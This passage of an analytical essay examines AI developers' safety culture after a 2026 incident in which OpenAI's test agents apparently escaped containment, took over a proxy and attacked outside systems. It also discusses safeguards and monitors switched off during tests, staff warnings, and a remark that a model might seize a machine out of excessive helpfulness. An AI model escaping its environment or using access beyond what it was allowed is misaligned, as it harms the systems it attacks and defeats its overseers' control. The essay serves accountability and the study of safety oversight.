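Outsiders who reported flaws also had mixed experiences. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, replied that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths, according to The New York Times. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. The Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, told OpenAI about a flaw that exposed users' private chats. Its report made no progress until one of its analysts contacted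 friends at OpenAI and Stuckey himself. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500.

OpenAI fixed the problem or rewarded the finders, so it did not ignore such reports altogether. But a reporting system that works mainly for people who know someone at the company will miss warnings from everyone else.

David Robinson complained that concerns had little effect at OpenAI, where he spent three and a half years, helped to write the Preparedness Framework and oversaw safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. After resigning, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he felt he should have stayed to fight for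 change, but thought this almost impossible at the speed the company was moving. His account is valuable because he gave his name and knew the safety process well, but it is one person's view, and people who resign in protest may be more critical than those who stay.

An agreement gives METR's staff access similar to that of an Anthropic employee. Under it, Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except in a few categories such as the designs of its models. This rule is more open than the one OpenAI set for Apollo Research, but a written rule does not show whether employees feel free to share information.

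### Did the companies pay for safety?

Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters on 29 September that AI companies' "internal safeguards have not been deployed" for models outsiders have not yet seen. He thought running with cyber safeguards off might have contributed to some of the recent incidents (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He did not point to a specific case. The article's summary also credits his colleague Sam Manning with the remark about safeguards, but the quoted words are Chan's.

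Chan is right about monitoring, but his criticism also covers switching off filters, which is a normal part of these tests and not a sign of carelessness. A system that watches an agent and alerts a person need not lower the agent's score. Yet OpenAI left its reasoning monitor out of the July tests, and Anthropic ran its tests without the monitoring it uses for released products. Leaving out monitoring may have saved computing power or staff time, but it added risk and made the tests little or no more accurate.

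Both companies have made much bigger sacrifices since July. OpenAI delayed its frontier training runs after the attack. In August, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to an unnamed source cited by The Indian Express, and in September it paused training of its most advanced models after another escape. Anthropic said in August that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

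The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is its announcement on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. Holding the model back means losing sales and giving competitors time to catch up. The decision also suggests that a warning from staff can now outweigh a release date. A few months earlier, by the employees' account, executives had put the release date first.

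The pauses are less clear evidence about safety culture, because they all followed an accident that had become public. Governments, customers and journalists were watching, so even a company that cared little about safety might have slowed down. Outside experts also told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's policy might have required it to pause development of the models behind the attack. If so, OpenAI had already promised some of the delay.

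Robinson argues that OpenAI generally relies on "iterative deployment", which he describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. The September decisions support the claim about pausing and holding back, but the July attack is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI keeps its models' capabilities within what it can safely manage.

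A long pause also doesn't guarantee lasting change. After Challenger, NASA stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years and reorganised its safety work. In 2003, it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam from the fuel tank struck a wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board that investigated the accident saw the same pattern as in the Challenger disaster. A better test of OpenAI would be whether it accepts a delay that hurts its business in a year without a public incident, over a risk nobody outside the company knows about.

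### Hindsight, surprise and competition

OpenAI's defenders could fairly say that the warnings it received look obvious only in hindsight. A large company receives many alerts, and investigators later pick out the few that mattered. This is a good defence of the on-call staff on 27 June, who had to judge one alert without knowing that an attack was coming.

It is a weaker defence of the company's leaders, because people had made similar criticisms before any accident had happened. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control very advanced AI, wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). The following year, Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* cited a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time it spent on safety testing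 to stay ahead of its rivals. On 1 July 2026, a week before the agents got out, OpenAI's Abhishek Bhardwaj told an audience that a model might try to take control of a machine out of excessive helpfulness, according to The Stack.

None of these people could have told the responders which alert to take seriously, but their warnings gave managers a reason to stop tests sooner when something looked wrong.

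A second defence is that the models improved faster than expected. A person connected with OpenAI told the Financial Times that the company had underestimated the model, according to *Model OpenAI przełamał zabezpieczenia. Eksperci mówią o „sygnale ostrzegawczym”* on the Polish business site Forsal.pl. OpenAI similarly says its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time.

Surprise at the model's ability explains some of the design faults, but developers test for dangerous capabilities because nobody knows how capable a model is. An environment that is safe only if the model performs as expected is poorly suited to such tests. Surprise also doesn't explain the restart on 7 July, when staff already knew that agents could take over the proxy. The same insider also blamed inadequate security preparation, and so did not think the model's ability was the whole explanation.

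Competition may explain the record better than culture does. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been using increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic to build the models with the best cyber abilities. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". It may seem unfair to single out one company's culture if every company faces the same pressure.

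The companies' records differ somewhat. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, called the problem in some sense "OpenAI-specific" because he thought the company had very bad security and sloppy training, but he added that its competitors were not much better. AISI also fits this explanation poorly, since it made a similar mistake though it doesn't compete for customers.

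Even where competition was the cause, the safety culture may still be weak. NASA was under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, and Vaughan partly attributed its culture to that pressure. Competition probably shapes the culture of AI companies in the same way. But competition does change the remedy, because one company may be unable to slow down for long unless its rivals do too.

### What incidents alone cannot show

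A serious accident is weaker evidence about an organisation's culture than people tend to assume. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are so complicated and closely connected that accidents are bound to happen even when competent people run them. A test environment with thousands of agents and many shared services may be such a system.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of developers with a weak safety culture would have had a serious escape in 2026, and 40% of those with a strong one. An outsider who thought a company equally likely to have either culture, and then learned that it had had an escape, should put the chance of a weak culture at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4), or about 67%. If 70% of developers with a strong culture would have had one, the chance is only about 53%, barely above the 50% the outsider started with.

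Comparing incident counts across companies is even less reliable. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had the largest known number of cases of worrying behaviour by its models. But OpenAI has searched its records very thoroughly, and a company that searched less would find fewer incidents and look safer. Companies also run different numbers of tests, and nobody can calculate an incident rate without knowing those numbers.

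Former employees' accounts are also an uneven sample. Much of the criticism from insiders concerns OpenAI, which may be because conditions there are worse or because more of its staff have left angry or know journalists. The lack of similar stories about Google or Meta is weak evidence that their staff are satisfied.

In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, written shortly after the attack, the blogger Linch urged journalists and researchers to investigate the social and organisational processes behind the failure. Much of the information they would need is in internal records.

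| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Messages between the on-call staff and other teams on 27 June | Whether staff believed they were allowed to stop the run |
| The approval to resume tests on 7 July | What the people who decided knew, and whether anyone objected |
| The two employees' emails and the full replies | Whether executives considered the warning before rejecting it |
| Every run that staff stopped in the past year | Whether people stop work when they are unsure, or only when they are certain |
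| Reports of near misses and the repairs that followed | How often a report led to a change, and how long it took |
| Launches to which safety or security staff objected | How often an objection delayed or changed a release |

Some of these records are easy to misread. If a company's staff have never stopped a run because of a false alarm, they are probably waiting too long to stop runs, even though the company may look efficient. A rise in near-miss reports can mean that people have become more willing to report them.

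Anonymous staff surveys would help show whether people are afraid to speak up, which is the hardest thing to judge from documents. In 2002, inspectors found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of a reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The American nuclear regulator later required the plant's owner to commission yearly independent assessments of its safety culture. An AI developer could hire an outside organisation to carry out similar assessments and publish the results.

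The survey could ask employees whether they have seen a safety problem in the past year, whether they reported it, what happened next, and whether they would report another. Answers from the teams that run dangerous tests should appear separately, because a company-wide average could hide a problem in one small group. At OpenAI, comparing answers from before and after the three dismissals would be especially useful, if the company has asked such questions before. Employees who own valuable shares may still hesitate to criticise their company, even anonymously, so an assessor should check the answers against records of what staff reported.
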